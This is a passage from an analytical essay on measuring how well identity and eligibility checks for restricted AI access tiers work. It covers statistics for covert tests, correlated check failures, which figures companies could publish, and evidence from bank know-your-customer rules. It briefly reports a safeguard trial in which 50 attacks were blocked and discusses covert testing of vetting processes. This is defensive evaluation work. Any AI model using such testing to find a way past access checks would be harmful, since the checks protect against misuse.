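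The trials also have to differ from one another. If the testers send 300 applications using only ten prepared identities, they have tested the identity checks closer to ten times than 300. Even if the checks caught all ten identities, that would only support a miss rate below about 26%.

Testing two checks separately can take fewer trials than testing the full process, but the results can be multiplied only if the checks are independent, which the company also has to test. If nobody passes either check in 100 trials each, both pass rates are probably below 3%. For independent checks, the chance of passing both would then probably be below 0.09% (3% of 3%). Reaching a similar result by testing the full process would take about 3,000 trials, fifteen times as many.

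### Measuring shared errors

To measure how often two checks fail together, the company has to run both on every test applicant, even those the first check rejects. Suppose it does this with 200 bad-faith test applicants. Twenty pass each check, including 12 who pass both.

| | Passes second check | Fails second check |
|---|---|---|
| Passes first check | 12 | 8 |
| Fails first check | 8 | 172 |

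If the checks were independent, the company would expect only two applicants to pass both (10% of 20). By the formula for correlated checks given earlier, the correlation is (0.06 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09, or about 0.56. With a sample of 200, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.75. But independent checks would hardly ever let 12 applicants through by chance, so the company can be confident that the checks share errors.

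If the company had stopped each application at the first failure, it would have seen 20 applicants pass the first check and 12 of those pass the second. The second check would have looked weak, with a pass rate of 60%. It actually stops 90% of bad-faith applicants, but many of those it misses also pass the first check. Tightening the second check might achieve little, and the company would do better to look for a source that the two checks share.

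Mixing different kinds of test applicants can also create a correlation, as in the earlier example of clumsy and skilled applicants. The company should calculate the correlation within each group as well as overall. The overall figure shows how many people get through, and the group figures help explain why.

### What companies should publish

Five figures together would give outsiders a fair idea of how a scheme performs.

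| Figure | How to measure it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptances | Covert tests, with the number of trials for each kind of applicant | Attackers more skilled than the testers |
| False rejections | Honest test applicants, plus a second review of randomly chosen refusals | People who never apply |
| Decision times | The median and the slowest 10%, from application to working access | Applicants who gave up |
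| Withdrawals | Number per 1,000 customers, with reasons | Whether a rise reflects worse approvals or better monitoring |
| Later misuse | Confirmed cases per 1,000 customers, and who discovered them | Anything nobody detected |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published error rates for its applicant checks, and no outside evaluator appears to have measured them. Anthropic gives target decision times, which don't show how long applicants actually wait. It also acknowledges that its filters wrongly block some secure coding and says it is working to reduce this, but gives no rate. In its Japanese application form for businesses, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, OpenAI predicts that its checks and other safeguards together will greatly reduce the risk of harm, but gives no supporting numbers.

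The closest thing to a test result comes from an Anthropic trial, reported by Help Net Security, in which the model's safeguards blocked all 50 attacks attempted without special access. If the attempts had been independent, this would suggest that fewer than about 6% of such attacks succeed, but they reused ten scenarios, so the upper limit is somewhat higher. These attacks also didn't test how easily someone could gain special access.

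The public evidence on false rejections consists of complaints. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user says they passed the identity check but were still refused, although Anthropic's programme had approved them immediately. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, another user says they lost an earlier approval when their paid plan lapsed in July 2026 and then couldn't get verified again. Both say support staff couldn't change the result. Two complaints can't establish a rate of false rejections, and readers can't tell whether OpenAI had good reasons for its decisions. Companies could answer such complaints with evidence if they published their own figures.

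Companies may object that publishing false acceptance rates would show attackers where to apply, which is a real risk if one company's checks are much worse than its competitors'. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a policy proposal for DNA companies, calls for enough ambiguity that a bad actor can't easily tell which company would let an order through. It also sets a public target for 90% of companies to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. AI companies could similarly publish combined results for the industry and give their individual results to a regulator or auditor.

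Details of a fault should stay private until the company has had time to fix it. Edison and colleagues waited more than 90 days after telling the DNA companies before publishing. An AI company could use the same delay, then publish how often the checks failed and the general cause without describing how the testers got through.

### Do bank checks reduce crime?

Banking has the longest experience with these checks, and leaders of FATF, which sets the international standard, have doubted that they work. In 2019 David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, said of banks' preventive measures, "There's a 100% failure rate." Two years later FATF's president complained that most banks and supervisors check whether forms are complete and pay little attention to the real risks. Findley and colleagues, who quote both men, add that scandals have touched every member of a leading group of international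 banks.

The checks also cause problems beyond the paperwork. *International Institutions and Spillover Effects* argues that efforts to reduce financial risk and illicit finance led large banks to close thousands of correspondent accounts, which banks in different countries use to pay each other. Smaller economies lost the most, and the study links these closures to lower trade. Most of the people harmed had done nothing wrong. An AI company could cause similar harm if it found it easier to refuse everyone from a country than to check each applicant.

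The covert tests measured whether firms followed the rules, not whether the rules prevent crime. There is some evidence that rules change behaviour. Countries with stricter laws in 2010 tended to have more compliant company-formation firms, although strictness accounted for only 17% of the variation between countries. Most firms that replied to the fictitious consultants either refused or asked for identification. A customer who wanted an anonymous company needed to send about 11 emails to get one, which might deter an impulsive fraudster but would hardly delay a professional.

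Defenders of the checks can also reply that the main benefits leave little evidence. Nobody counts the criminals who never tried to open an account because they would have had to show a passport. And when police investigate a crime, a verified name can lead them to a company owner they couldn't otherwise identify. I find this second argument more persuasive. Deterrence is plausible too, but it is much harder to confirm because it depends on guessing what people would have done.

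AI companies could collect more data on how well their checks work than banks have. Each time a company confirms misuse, it can record whether the verified identity led to the person responsible, to a victim of identity theft or to nobody. After 50 cases, it would have a rough idea of how useful its records are for tracing people who misuse its systems.

A company could measure deterrence by requiring an identity check for a randomly chosen half of the customers of a low-risk service and comparing misuse between the halves. If the check reduced detected misuse from 2 customers per 1,000 to 1, the company would need about 23,500 customers in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A popular programming interface has enough customers, but a restricted security tier doesn't, and leaving half its applicants unchecked would be too dangerous anyway.
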